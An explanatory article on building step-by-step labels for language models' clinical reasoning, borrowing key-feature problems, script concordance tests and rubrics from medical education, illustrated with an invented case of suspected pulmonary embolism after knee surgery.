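# Designing step labels for clinical reasoning from medical education's tests: script concordance, key features and diagnostic rubrics

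## Why clinical reasoning is hard to label step by step

A step label is a judgment on one step of a written chain of reasoning. AI developers use step labels to train and test language models, which often write out their reasoning before they answer. The practice is well established in mathematics, but clinical reasoning is harder to label because competent doctors often disagree about a step and several routes can lead to sound care. Medical teachers have faced the same problem with human trainees for decades, and they developed script concordance tests, key-feature problems and rubrics for written diagnoses to deal with it. People who design clinical step labels, or decide whether to trust somebody else's, can borrow from that work.

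### Outcome supervision and process supervision

To improve a model's reasoning, a developer needs some signal of when that reasoning is good. The easiest signal to get is the final answer. In outcome supervision, the developer compares that answer with an answer key and gives the whole solution one mark. In process supervision, the developer marks each step separately. Developers can use either kind of mark to train a reward model, a second model that predicts the marks for solutions nobody has graded. A model that scores reasoning steps is called a step verifier, or a process reward model when developers use its scores in training.

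In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model takes a question $q$ and a full response $x$ and outputs one number, $p = \text{ORM}(q, x)$, the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model outputs a number for each step $t$:

$$p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

This is the probability that step $x_t$ is correct, given the question and the steps before it.

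Marking each step costs far more than marking only the final answer, so the benefit has to justify the expense. One argument for step marks is that a bad mark on a whole solution does not show where it went wrong. Another is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and marking only the answer rewards that reasoning.

### The scheme from mathematics

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for step labelling in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their labellers read a model's solutions to hard competition problems and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step was reasonable, correct, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step met the same criteria and also made progress towards the solution. Every other step was negative. Elsewhere, the paper uses "neutral" more loosely for ambiguous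 steps, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. The two descriptions don't quite match, but the difference mattered little. To score a whole solution, the team had to count neutral steps as either positive or negative, and counting them as positive worked best.

Several other choices in the scheme matter for medicine. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards one path. To qualify for the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. In the main phase, labelling stopped at the first negative step. The team multiplied the step probabilities to get the verifier's score for a whole solution, which was the probability that every step was correct. After filtering, the dataset held about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

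Lightman and colleagues tested the step verifier by having a model write many solutions to each problem and letting the verifier pick one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a held-out set of problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. They said that nobody knew how far the result would apply beyond mathematics.

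Since 2023, developers have looked for ways around the cost of human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the main one, Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the step's score is the share of finishes that reach the right answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that some developers now train step verifiers with formal verification tools instead of human annotators. Others have extended step verifiers to AI agents, where it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so they estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome. All these methods depend on something outside the label, either a known result or a mechanical checker.

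### What doctors do when they reason

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model Responses*, note that no single definition of clinical reasoning is generally accepted. Their working definition draws on accounts of a repeated cycle in which a clinician gathers information, forms and revises a picture of the patient's problem, and uses it to decide on diagnosis and management. Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, a set of tests built on real emergency-room notes, use a narrower definition that is easier to score: revising the probability of each candidate diagnosis as evidence arrives. The differential diagnosis is the ranked list of candidates that could explain the patient's findings.

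Experienced doctors do much of their reasoning quickly, and the usual explanation is that they rely on illness scripts, which are organised knowledge of how diseases present. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) describes scripts as networks of knowledge that activate automatically early in a consultation. Scripts let a doctor fit new findings to old knowledge, spot what does not belong and predict how an illness will unfold. On this theory, experts have better-organised knowledge than other people but no better general problem-solving skill. In one experiment the paper cites, people judged a finding faster when it was highly typical of the proposed disease, or incompatible with it, than when it was merely atypical.

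If that is right, experts do much of their work before there is any step to write down, and step labels grade a written chain that is partly a reconstruction. A similar caution applies to language models, whose stated reasons may not be what produced their answers. Jiang and colleagues use the term "expressed clinical reasoning" for this reason.

Checking final answers is a poor way to find what models still get wrong. On October 22, 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which the company announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its working diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it named the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal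 of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. These margins are large, though the physicians worked without specialist teams and the study did not measure patient outcomes.

The quality of the steps therefore remains an open question. Microsoft's benchmark recorded which evidence the system requested and what the tests would cost, but the 83% figure covers only final diagnoses. Mehandru and colleagues criticize most medical benchmarks for measuring a model's decisions and largely neglecting the reasoning behind them. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) provides some direct evidence of a gap, reporting a study in which models did well on the final diagnosis but worse on the differential.

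### A case in six steps

An invented patient makes the labelling problem concrete. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department suddenly breathless, ten days after a knee replacement. It hurts to breathe in. Her heart rate is 108, her oxygen saturation is 93% and her blood pressure is normal. She has no fever, and her lungs sound clear. The operated leg is swollen and tender. She has no history of clots or cancer, is not coughing up blood and takes no anticoagulant (a drug that prevents clotting). A language model writes:

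1. Sudden breathlessness soon after surgery raises the possibility of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung.
2. Pneumonia, a heart attack or a collapsed lung could also explain it, but the clear lungs and absence of fever make pneumonia less likely.
3. The fast heart rate and low oxygen make pulmonary embolism more likely.
4. The swollen, tender leg suggests a clot in the deep veins, which makes pulmonary embolism more likely still.
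5. Pulmonary embolism is now the leading diagnosis, and her Wells score is 9, which means high probability.
6. This is suspected pulmonary embolism, so she needs a CT scan of the lung arteries now, without a D-dimer blood test first.

The chain agrees with the current guideline from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and eight other societies (Creager et al., 2026). The guideline lists breathlessness and pain on breathing in as the most common symptoms, and recent surgery as a risk factor. The Wells score is a points system for estimating the probability of pulmonary embolism before any test. She gets 1.5 points for surgery in the past four weeks, 1.5 for a heart rate above 100, 3 for leg signs of a clot and 3 because pulmonary embolism is more likely than the alternatives. Her total is 9, and any score above 6 is high. The guideline recommends imaging, preferably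 CT, for patients whose probability is above 50%.

Below 50%, clinicians use the D-dimer test, which detects fragments of broken-down clot. A result under ten times the patient's age, here 580 micrograms per litre, effectively rules out pulmonary embolism without a scan.

### Where the mathematics scheme fails

A step in algebra follows from the line above it or it doesn't, and a labeller who is unsure can usually work it out. Try the same with step 4, the swollen leg. A leg ten days out from a knee replacement is often swollen and tender anyway. One doctor gives the three points for leg signs and another withholds them. The three points for "more likely than other diagnoses" are a judgment by definition. So six of her nine points rest on opinion, and the guideline prints two ways of grouping the total:

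| What the doctor counts | Wells score | Three-level grouping | Two-level grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery and heart rate only | 3 | Moderate | Unlikely |
| Also pulmonary embolism as the leading diagnosis | 6 | Moderate | Likely |
| Also the leg signs | 9 | High | Likely |

In the middle row, careful doctors can choose different next steps without either making a mistake. A score of 6 is moderate on one grouping, which permits the blood test first, and "likely" on the other, which more naturally suggests the scan. They can also reasonably disagree about what to do after the blood test. A result of 550 is low enough to stop under the age-adjusted rule. Under the YEARS algorithm, an alternative that the guideline also supports, the limit drops to 500 once pulmonary embolism is the most likely diagnosis, so she goes for a scan.

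Jiang and colleagues therefore replace the mathematical test with a softer one. A step must be clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point, but it need not follow with logical necessity, and a valid alternative route should also earn credit. This seems the right standard, though they have not yet tested whether raters using their rubric agree with each other.

Physicians may not agree on how to label each step. Mehandru and colleagues had two attending emergency physicians independently judge how each new piece of evidence changed the likelihood of several diagnoses, on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. The two gave exactly the same score 52.6% of the time, well below the 75% agreement that Lightman's team required of its labellers. The comparison is a little unfair, because five points leave more room to differ than three labels, and exact agreement counts +1 against +2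 as just as much of a disagreement as −2 against +2. The physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses correlated at 0.766, which suggests that they often reached similar conclusions after scoring the steps differently. A third physician settled the disagreements, which produced an answer key but discarded the information that two qualified people had differed.

Judging the reasoning by its outcome doesn't help much. Creager and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of patients whom doctors evaluate for pulmonary embolism turn out to have it. This woman is more likely than that to have one, but her scan could still be clear, and outcome supervision would then count a well-reasoned suspicion as an error. It can also reward a false step. If step 4 were replaced with the false claim "her normal blood pressure rules out a heart attack", the chain would still lead to the same scan and, if she has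 a clot, the right diagnosis. Monte Carlo estimation would probably give the false step a high score, because most continuations from it would still end in pulmonary embolism. Showing labellers the final answer, which did little harm in algebra, carries a similar risk here, because a doctor who knows that the scan found a clot will judge the reasoning about the swollen leg more favourably.

The rules for combining marks also cause problems. Stopping at the first bad step makes sense in a proof, where everything after an error is suspect. But a doctor can reject step 4 and still reach the scan, with a score of 6 and the two-level grouping. Multiplying the step probabilities is worse. Suppose a verifier gives five steps 0.95 each and the leg step 0.5, because experts split evenly on it. The chain scores $0.95^5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.39$, while a chain that omits the leg scores $0.95^5 \approx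 0.77$. A model trained on such scores would learn to omit contestable evidence that a doctor should report.

Omissions are even harder to label, because there is no step to attach the label to. The six steps never mention treatment while the patient waits for her scan. *Top Take-Home Messages for the Emergency Physician* (de Wit, 2026), a summary of the same guideline, advises that starting an anticoagulant before a delayed scan may benefit patients with suspected embolism above a certain severity, if their bleeding risk is low. The chain ought to include a step on whether that advice covers a woman ten days after knee surgery, but a labeller could mark all six steps positive without noticing that this one is missing.

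### Three tests from medical education

Key-feature problems can help in choosing which steps to label. A key feature is a decision that is critical to resolving a case and that people often get wrong. Each problem consists of a short case with questions about only those decisions.

Script concordance tests address disagreement over a single step. The examinee judges how a new finding, such as the swollen leg, changes the likelihood of a stated hypothesis, and the answer is scored against those of an expert panel.

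Examiners use rubrics to grade free-text answers, because two good answers may share hardly a sentence. A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points or described levels, so an examiner can credit a sound differential diagnosis however the writer reached it.

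## Choosing which steps to label: key-feature problems

An expert who labels all six steps in the breathless woman's case spends as much time on the obvious steps as on the ones that determine her care. Examiners in medical education once marked trainees in much the same way, but they stopped because of the results.

### Why examiners gave up marking everything

By the mid-1980s, the most popular written test of clinical decision-making was the patient management problem. Farmer and Page (2005), in *A practical guide to assessing clinical decision-making skills*, describe it as a written case followed by sections on history, physical examination, investigations and diagnosis. One case could take up to 90 minutes, and candidates earned points for the useful actions they chose. Teachers liked the format because it looked like real practice, but the scores were unreliable, and experienced doctors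 did not beat junior ones by the margin that examiners expected. Scores also tracked those on plain knowledge tests so closely that the long cases added little. Candidates often earned marks for gathering data thoroughly when they should have earned them for making good decisions.

The case of the breathless woman can show that last fault. Suppose an examiner lists 20 useful actions and gives a point for each. One candidate takes a full history, orders every blood test and a chest X-ray, and scores 17, but never orders the CT scan and so misses the clot. Another scores only 8, although those eight actions include the scan. Step labels carry the same risk if a developer rewards reasoning for its number of good steps, because a model can always add more safe ones.

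In 1987, two medical educators, Georges Bordage and Gordon Page, proposed the alternative of asking only about the decisions critical to resolving a case. The Medical Council of Canada, which examines doctors for licensing, developed the idea in a project from 1986 to 1992, then replaced the patient management problems in its qualifying examination with key-feature problems.

In its *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012), the Council defines a key feature as any of three things: an essential step in resolving a problem, a step where examinees are most likely to make errors, or a difficult aspect of handling the problem in practice. Farmer and Page are stricter, asking problem writers to find the essential steps first and treat likely errors and difficulty as secondary. Their order suits step labels better because a model can make frequent mistakes that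 don't affect the patient.

New question writers find it hard to stop testing everything. In the Council's example, a patient has knee pain, and the key feature might be to include septic arthritis, a joint infection, among the possible diagnoses. New residents are most likely to miss that diagnosis. A candidate who lists three other reasonable diagnoses gets no points for them, because points for easy answers would make the score worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones.

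### Writing a problem, in order

The case writer begins by choosing a clinical problem, the patient's age group, the type of situation and the place of care. The Medical Council of Canada warns against problems that are too broad, such as "alcohol abuse", because nobody can list all their critical steps. "Alcohol withdrawal" is narrow enough to be manageable. For new graduates, the Council prefers typical presentations because nearly everyone fails the atypical ones, so those cases don't separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. The place of care matters because a family doctor's office cannot offer the same tests as an emergency department.

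Next come the key features. Writers think of several real patients with the problem, ask which steps were critical for them, and keep two or three. Each key feature states a condition and a task, sometimes with a qualifier such as "leading" or "immediate". One of the Council's worked cases concerns bleeding late in pregnancy:

- Given a pregnant woman with third-trimester bleeding and no abdominal pain, the candidate will consider placenta previa (a placenta that lies too low in the womb) as a leading diagnosis.
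- The candidate will avoid a pelvic examination, which could cause fatal bleeding.
- The candidate will avoid sending her home.
- The candidate will order a pelvic ultrasound.

This case has four key features, one more than usual, and two of them are actions to avoid. Each names a single specific action. The Council would reject "manage appropriately", and it would split "include a deep-vein clot in the differential diagnosis and order a scan" into two key features.

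The writer composes the scenario only after that. In this example, a 24-year-old woman, 31 weeks pregnant, has soaked three sanitary pads with bright red blood, but the bleeding has now stopped. The wording stays close to what a patient would say, such as "coughing up blood" rather than "hemoptysis", because technical terms give weaker candidates a hint. The Council's check for each question is whether a candidate can answer it without reading the scenario. If so, the question probably tests recall.

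The writer then decides whether candidates will write in their answers or choose from a menu. Write-in answers suit diagnoses and treatments, while menus suit history-taking and physical examination, where candidates could phrase the same answer in many ways, and laboratory tests, which doctors already order from a list. A menu usually has 15 to 20 options, and the best way to find tempting wrong ones is a trial run in which people write in their own answers. Menus are cheaper to mark, but the Council found that write-in questions distinguished better between stronger and weaker candidates, especially near the pass mark. Write-in answers also need more checking. In the last year of the format, according to the Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2024* (2024), two physicians marked each one independently and a third settled any discrepancy. Staff reviewed any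 question on which the two markers agreed less than 90% of the time.

The last step is to write the scoring key, which lists the answers that earn credit and their acceptable synonyms. The writer attaches published references to support these answers. Colleagues who have not seen the problem should then try it and challenge it. Some keys contain mistakes. The Council's own guide prints the key for the bleeding case twice, and one version has the wrong number beside a forbidden option, so a marker who went by the number would give a zero for ordering a routine clotting test.

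### Partial credit, limits and zeros

Each key feature is worth one point, which writers can split among several answers. In a case about a man with repeated seizures, the candidate telephones someone who knows him and chooses what to ask. Questions about alcohol, street drugs, diabetes and medication earn a quarter of a point each. Writers could give more weight to the answers they consider more important, but the Medical Council of Canada advises against it because research has shown that unequal weights do not make scores more reliable.

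The Council averages the key features within each case, then averages the cases. With $N$ cases, $m_i$ key features in case $i$ and a score $k_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each key feature, the examination score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}k_{ij}$$

A case with four key features therefore counts for no more than a case with one.

Partial credit alone would bring back the old problem, since a candidate could tick every option and collect every point. Selection limits prevent this. A question may allow one answer or "up to" a stated number, and anyone who goes over gets zero. Some questions invite candidates to choose "as many as are appropriate", but the scoring key sets a maximum they cannot see. In the bleeding case, the menu has 16 options and the hidden maximum is six. A candidate who names the right diagnosis and makes all the right choices but ticks a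 seventh option loses credit for all three key features in that question, and their case score drops from 1 to 0.25. These limits matter for language models too, since a model can write an extra item with almost no additional computation.

Ordinary wrong answers lose no points. Farmer and Page explain that negative marking adds nothing to reliability and may measure a candidate's willingness to take risks. But a candidate who gives a dangerous answer can lose all the marks for that question, whatever else the response contains, though the rest of the case still counts.

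The Council calls these "killer" responses and restricts them to harm that nobody else would prevent. If a new graduate orders an unnecessary angiogram, a radiologist or cardiologist will cancel it, so the order need not score zero. But nobody would intervene if a doctor sent a patient home in the middle of the night. The same test works for AI, though the answer depends on how people use the model. A physician who must approve a draft can catch a wrong drug in it, but nobody checks an order that the software places by itself, so a step label designed for one product may be too lenient for the other. Designers should still keep the list short, because too many killer responses make a question worse at telling strong candidates from weak ones.

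### Why many short cases beat a few long ones

The strongest argument for testing only a few steps is case specificity, which means that skill on one clinical problem poorly predicts skill on another. A doctor who handles chest pain well may handle seizures badly. The Medical Council of Canada reports that two problems typically share less than 10 to 15% of the variance in performance, which means a correlation below about 0.4. Scores on an examination with a few long cases therefore depend heavily on which cases the examiners chose.

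Cronbach's alpha, which usually falls between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the parts of a test rank the same people. The Council's examination fitted 32 short cases into three and a half hours and reached an alpha of about 0.70. About ten patient management problems would have filled the same time. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens to a reliability of $\rho$ when a test becomes $k$ times as long:

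$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If an examiner kept only ten of the 32 cases, alpha would fall to about 0.42. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 55 cases. The Council's estimate is 45 to 50, and rounding in the 0.70 could explain the difference. Either way, the format has fallen short of its early promise. On the Council's figures, four hours of testing would give a reliability of about 0.73, compared with the potential 0.8 that Farmer and Page cite.

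Adding cases improves a test's reliability much more than adding questions to each case. The Council considers two or three key features per case best, and found that a fourth question tends to be redundant. It calculates reliability from its 32 cases rather than from the roughly 71 key features in them, because answers about the same patient are not independent.

Case specificity is therefore a reason to label fewer steps in each of more chains. Six hundred labels will cover 100 chains at six steps each or 200 chains at three, and the second plan samples twice as many cases. A developer who reports results on 600 labelled steps also has far fewer than 600 independent observations. But the figures on case specificity come from people. A language model has been trained on text about nearly every disease, and its weaknesses may be distributed differently across cases. Developers can check this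 by correlating the scores of several models across cases before choosing a plan.

### How well the format works

Doctors seem to agree on which steps matter. In a 1995 study that the Medical Council of Canada describes, directors of clinical training across Canada endorsed 92% of the key features that the examination committee had written. The directors also came up with 94% of the committee's key features themselves when given only the problem, the patient's age and the situation. By contrast, the two emergency physicians in *ER-Reason* gave the same score to a piece of evidence only about half the time. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and the committee had already discarded anything its members could not agree on. Still, doctors who disagree about how far a finding shifts a diagnosis may well agree that the case depends on it.

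*Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making* (McNamara, Scott and colleagues, 2023) collects earlier evidence on key-feature scores. Examinations with 25 to 40 cases have reached alphas between 0.7 and 0.9. Scores on high-stakes examinations with key-feature cases also correlated with later complaints to medical regulators and with how well patients kept to their blood pressure treatment. Few written tests have any such demonstrated link with practice. These correlations don't prove that good key-feature decisions caused better care, but step labels for language models will eventually need evidence of this kind.

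Small examinations give less reliable scores. In *Validation and perception of a key feature problem examination in neurology*, Grumer, Brüstle and colleagues (2019) gave students in Freiburg an hour to answer 12 problems with 44 key features. Alpha was 0.73 for all 84 students but fell to 0.53 after the team removed three who had quit early, whose near-zero scores across many problems had inflated it. The remaining 81 students averaged 56% on this examination and 82% on a multiple-choice examination for the same course.

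The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.365. The formats probably do measure somewhat different abilities, but they overlap more than this figure suggests, because two unreliable tests cannot correlate strongly even if they measure the same ability. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas, which gives $0.365/\sqrt{0.53 \times 0.76} \approx 0.58$. The multiple-choice examination also covered more topics, which may have lowered the correlation further. Grumer and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they take the correlation as support for the view that one format measures facts and the other clinical reasoning. Their own raters judged that 12 of the 44 key-feature questions tested only recall.

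McNamara and colleagues built their own examination, on the early diagnosis of cerebral palsy. Ten experts wrote 21 cases. Nineteen physicians started the examination and ten finished it, and seven of the ten said it took too long. The team cut it to 11 cases and reported an alpha of 0.82, which is high for so few cases. However, an alpha from ten people is very imprecise. A new group would probably produce a lower one, because the team kept cases partly for how well they separated those same ten physicians, then calculated alpha from the same answers. The researchers have not yet shown that scores predict how early a physician diagnoses real children.

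In this pilot, write-in questions again separated strong and weak candidates better than menus did, with an average discrimination of 0.32 against 0.18. A scoring key for free text usually needs revision, even when experts wrote the first draft. An independent marker matched the research team 88.3% of the time at first, and 95.2% after they had refined the key together.

### Canada drops its key-feature cases

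Canada made the key-feature format famous but no longer uses it in its main medical examination. The Medical Council of Canada announced in *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023) that it would remove all 38 clinical decision-making cases starting in April 2025. The examination now consists of 230 multiple-choice questions, according to the Council's *MCCQE* page.

The Council wanted a shorter examination, a better experience for candidates and faster results, and it maintained that multiple-choice questions would test clinical decisions just as validly. It did not say that the cases had failed to measure decision-making, so its decision is better evidence about their practical burden than about their validity. Grumer and colleagues had argued against this kind of substitution, though their correlation is modest support for the argument.

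Parts of the key-feature format survive in a therapeutics examination that helps select physicians trained abroad, although the Medical Council of Canada does not call its questions key-feature problems. The Council's *Changes to the TDM Examination in 2026* (2025) set out a new format that mixes multiple-choice questions with short menus. The current instructions, in *TDM Examination multiple-choice and short-menu questions*, describe 55 cases, limits on how many options a candidate may select and no penalty for wrong answers.

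### Language models and key-feature problems

Two searches of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no study that gave key-feature problems to a language model. One may exist in the computer science literature, since PubMed covers little of that field. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of tests, given to models that are now old.

*Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (2023) tested ChatGPT stage by stage on 36 published cases. ChatGPT answered 71.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on the final diagnosis, at 76.9%, and worst on the initial differential diagnosis, a pattern that HealthDay reported again for newer models in 2026. A key-feature score would show whether a model missed a critical decision or a trivial one, which these averages cannot show because they treat every question alike.

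The choice between menus and write-in answers also seems to matter for models. *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)* (2025) found that GPT-4 performed at a passing standard for a final-year student but was less accurate without answer options. Write-in answers are therefore preferable in key-feature problems for models, as the Canadian examiners found them to be for diagnosis and treatment.

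Current models are much stronger, and they may not make mistakes where students do. The Canadian committee had to imagine where a barely competent graduate would go wrong, but a developer can observe where a model does. If a model writes 50 chains for the same case, experts can see which decisions vary and which go wrong, then choose key features from those that also matter to the patient.

### Choosing steps in the running case

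If an expert can label only three of the six steps in the breathless woman's chain, the best choices are step 4 on the swollen leg, step 5 on the leading diagnosis and step 6 on the CT scan.

| Step | Key feature | Credit | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Given breathlessness ten days after a knee replacement, judge how far the swollen, tender leg points to a clot | Doctors disagree | Not yet clear |
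| 5 | Given all her findings, name the leading diagnosis | Pulmonary embolism, or a synonym | More than one leading diagnosis |
| 6 | Given a stated probability above 50%, choose the next test | CT scan of the lung arteries, without waiting for a D-dimer | Sending her home, or ordering more tests than the limit allows |

Step 4 is worth labeling because it can add three points to the Wells score and careful doctors differ about it. Step 5 is probably easy for a current model, but it should be labeled too, because the choice of leading diagnosis can add another three points and lower the D-dimer limit under the YEARS rule. Adding up the points takes no expertise, so a program can check the total.

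Step 6 ties credit for the CT scan to the probability already stated, so the labeller can judge whether the decision fits the reasoning before it. A doctor who discounts the leg findings may reach a lower probability and reasonably choose the D-dimer test first. If the key required a CT scan regardless, that doctor would lose credit twice for one disagreement. The key therefore needs another line that credits the D-dimer test in chains that put the probability below 50%.

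Step 1, which raises pulmonary embolism, and step 3, on her heart rate and oxygen, are easy to leave unlabeled. A chain can't name pulmonary embolism as the leading diagnosis without having considered it, so the label on step 5 covers most of what a label on step 1 would show. With a less typical patient, step 1 might be the most important step to label. In step 3, seeing that a heart rate of 108 is above 100 takes no judgment, and the Wells score gives no points for low oxygen.

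Step 2, the list of alternatives, is harder to leave out. It mentions a heart attack and a collapsed lung but gives a reason only against pneumonia. Under the Canadian rules, the writer would still omit it here and build another case around it, perhaps one in which the chest pain could easily be cardiac.

The same method helps with omissions. Writers list key features before they see any answers, so a chain that never reaches a listed decision can score zero for it. For example, a writer who considers it critical to decide whether to start an anticoagulant before the scan can make that decision a key feature. The writer would then add to the scenario how long the scanner will be busy and how likely the patient is to bleed. This case already has three key features, so the question would fit better in a second case.

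### The price of unlabelled steps

Suppose step 2 also included the false claim that normal blood pressure rules out a heart attack. The claim could harm the next patient, but all three labels could still be positive because the steps they cover would not change.

Examiners can accept gaps like this because they want to know how good a candidate is, and they can judge that from a sample of decisions across many cases. But a developer who rewards a model thousands of times for only three kinds of step gives it no direct incentive to keep the other steps accurate. Marking only key features is therefore safer for testing a model than for training one.

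Experts can reduce the risk of missing errors in skipped steps by labeling a random sample of them. If they check $n$ steps and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below $3/n$, a standard approximation for a 95% limit. For 300 steps, that limit is 1%. The list of dangerous statements can also apply to the whole chain, so that a false reassurance about a heart attack counts wherever it appears.

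Key features also save less expert time than they first seem to. McNamara and colleagues cite an estimate that an experienced team needs up to three hours to write one case, so 200 new cases could take 600 hours before anyone labels a step. Developers can reduce this time by adapting real patient records. The Council recommends working from real patients anyway, because invented laboratory values can contradict each other.

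Step 4 still has a more basic problem. *Writing Effective Clinical Decision Making Questions Using the 'Key Feature' Approach*, Abdullah's guide for University of Toronto question writers, lists "controversial or debatable answers" among the pitfalls to avoid. A writer following this advice would drop the swollen leg or rewrite the scenario until every doctor read it the same way. The examination would be easier to mark, but the labels would no longer cover the finding on which this patient's doctors are most likely to disagree.

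## Turning a step into a question for an expert panel

Doctors disagree about the swollen leg, so a writer of key-feature problems would leave it out and a writer of script concordance tests (SCTs) would include it. The SCT format reduces a judgment to a question that a doctor can answer in about a minute, so a developer can ask 15 doctors separately and keep all 15 answers.

### The form of the question

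*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) gives the standard instructions. A few sentences describe a patient whose problem has more than one reasonable answer. Each question about the patient has three parts. The first ("if you were thinking of") names a diagnosis, test or treatment, and the second ("and then you were to find") adds one finding. In the third, the examinee rates how the finding changes their view of that diagnosis, test or treatment, on a scale from −2 to +2.

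For the breathless woman, the vignette would describe her case without mentioning the leg. The question would then be:

| If you were thinking of | And then you find | This diagnosis becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | The operated leg is swollen and tender | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |

Examinees earn full credit for the panel's most popular answer and partial credit for less popular ones. An answer of 0 means the finding makes no difference, not "I don't know." Fournier and colleagues point out that it takes experience to call a finding irrelevant. A labelling form should therefore have a separate box for doctors who can't judge, or their uncertainty will look like a firm opinion.

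### What the five numbers mean

Tests use the same numbers but differ in the words attached to them. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013), in *Script concordance testing*, revised the 2008 wording, and Wan (2015), in *Using the script concordance test to assess clinical reasoning skills*, prefers a third version.

| Answer | Fournier and colleagues | Lubarsky and colleagues | Wan |
|---|---|---|---|
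| −2 | Very unlikely | Ruled out or almost ruled out | Much less likely |
| −1 | Unlikely | Less likely | Less likely |
| 0 | Neither likely nor unlikely | Neither more nor less likely | Neither more nor less likely |
| +1 | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| +2 | Very likely | Certain or almost certain | Much more likely |

"Less likely" describes a change, while "ruled out" describes where the probability ends up. The first two scales mix the two meanings, which can distort the answers. Bayes' rule shows how. If $H$ is the diagnosis, $E$ is the finding, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the diagnosis before and after it, then

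$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose it is 3 for the swollen leg. A doctor who starts at 40% ends at 67%, which is "more likely", or +1, while one who starts at 90% ends at 96%, which is "almost certain", or +2. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but their answers differ because they started with different probabilities.

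Wan's wording avoids most of this problem because every answer describes a change. Wan's own reason is that a few findings seldom settle a diagnosis, so doctors rarely choose an extreme such as "ruled out". Duggan and Charlin (2012), in *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students’ clinical reasoning*, found that many colleagues disliked extreme terms, and they also advise a one-dimensional scale. Wan's version suits step labels best because a step like "this makes pulmonary embolism more likely still" claims a change. A step that claims to rule something out needs a separate question about the final probability.

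For tests and treatments, the scale runs from useless to very useful or, if the issue is risk, from contraindicated to indicated. In one of Fournier and colleagues' examples, a doctor considers a CT scan for suspected pulmonary embolism in an elderly patient with a history of mild kidney trouble. The scan could settle the diagnosis, but the contrast dye could damage the kidneys.

### Rewriting the steps

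To turn a step into a question, the designer puts everything the chain has already established into the vignette, then separates the hypothesis from the new finding. The designer also translates the chain's words into a number, which the panel does not see.

| Step | Hypothesis or option | New finding | Update in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pneumonia | Clear lungs, no fever | −1 |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism | Heart rate 108, oxygen saturation 93% | +1 |
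| 4 | Pulmonary embolism | Swollen, tender operated leg | +1 |
| 6 | D-dimer test before any scan | Swollen, tender operated leg | −1 or −2 |

Steps 2 and 3 each combine two findings. If doctors might weigh the two findings differently, the designer should split the question, although the chain doesn't give a separate update for each half. Step 6 fits less well because the reason for rejecting the D-dimer test is the high overall probability, and the chain doesn't show how much the leg contributed to that probability.

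The panel answers a question about the patient without seeing the model's sentence, because doctors who had just read "more likely still" might go along with it. This also saves money, since one set of answers can label every chain that discusses the leg from a similar starting point.

Fournier and colleagues advise against following one patient through a series of developing questions, because the answers then depend on one another. A chain of reasoning does follow one patient, so step labels can't fully follow this advice. Writing a fresh vignette for each step, with the earlier findings stated as facts, at least stops a doctor's opinion of step 3 from affecting their answer on step 4. As with key features, all the answers about one patient still count as a single case for reliability.

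Turning a step into a panel question loses some of the reasoning. If a better chain said that the leg makes a clot more likely "although the operation alone could explain the swelling", it would get the same +1 as the original step 4. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes SCTs in general as a constrained proxy that cannot score a free-text account of uncertainty.

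### Steps that do not fit

Lubarsky and colleagues consider it somewhat misleading to say that an SCT measures clinical reasoning, because it tests only how examinees interpret data. The question writer supplies both the hypothesis and the finding, so the answer cannot show whether the examinee would have thought of pulmonary embolism or looked at the leg.

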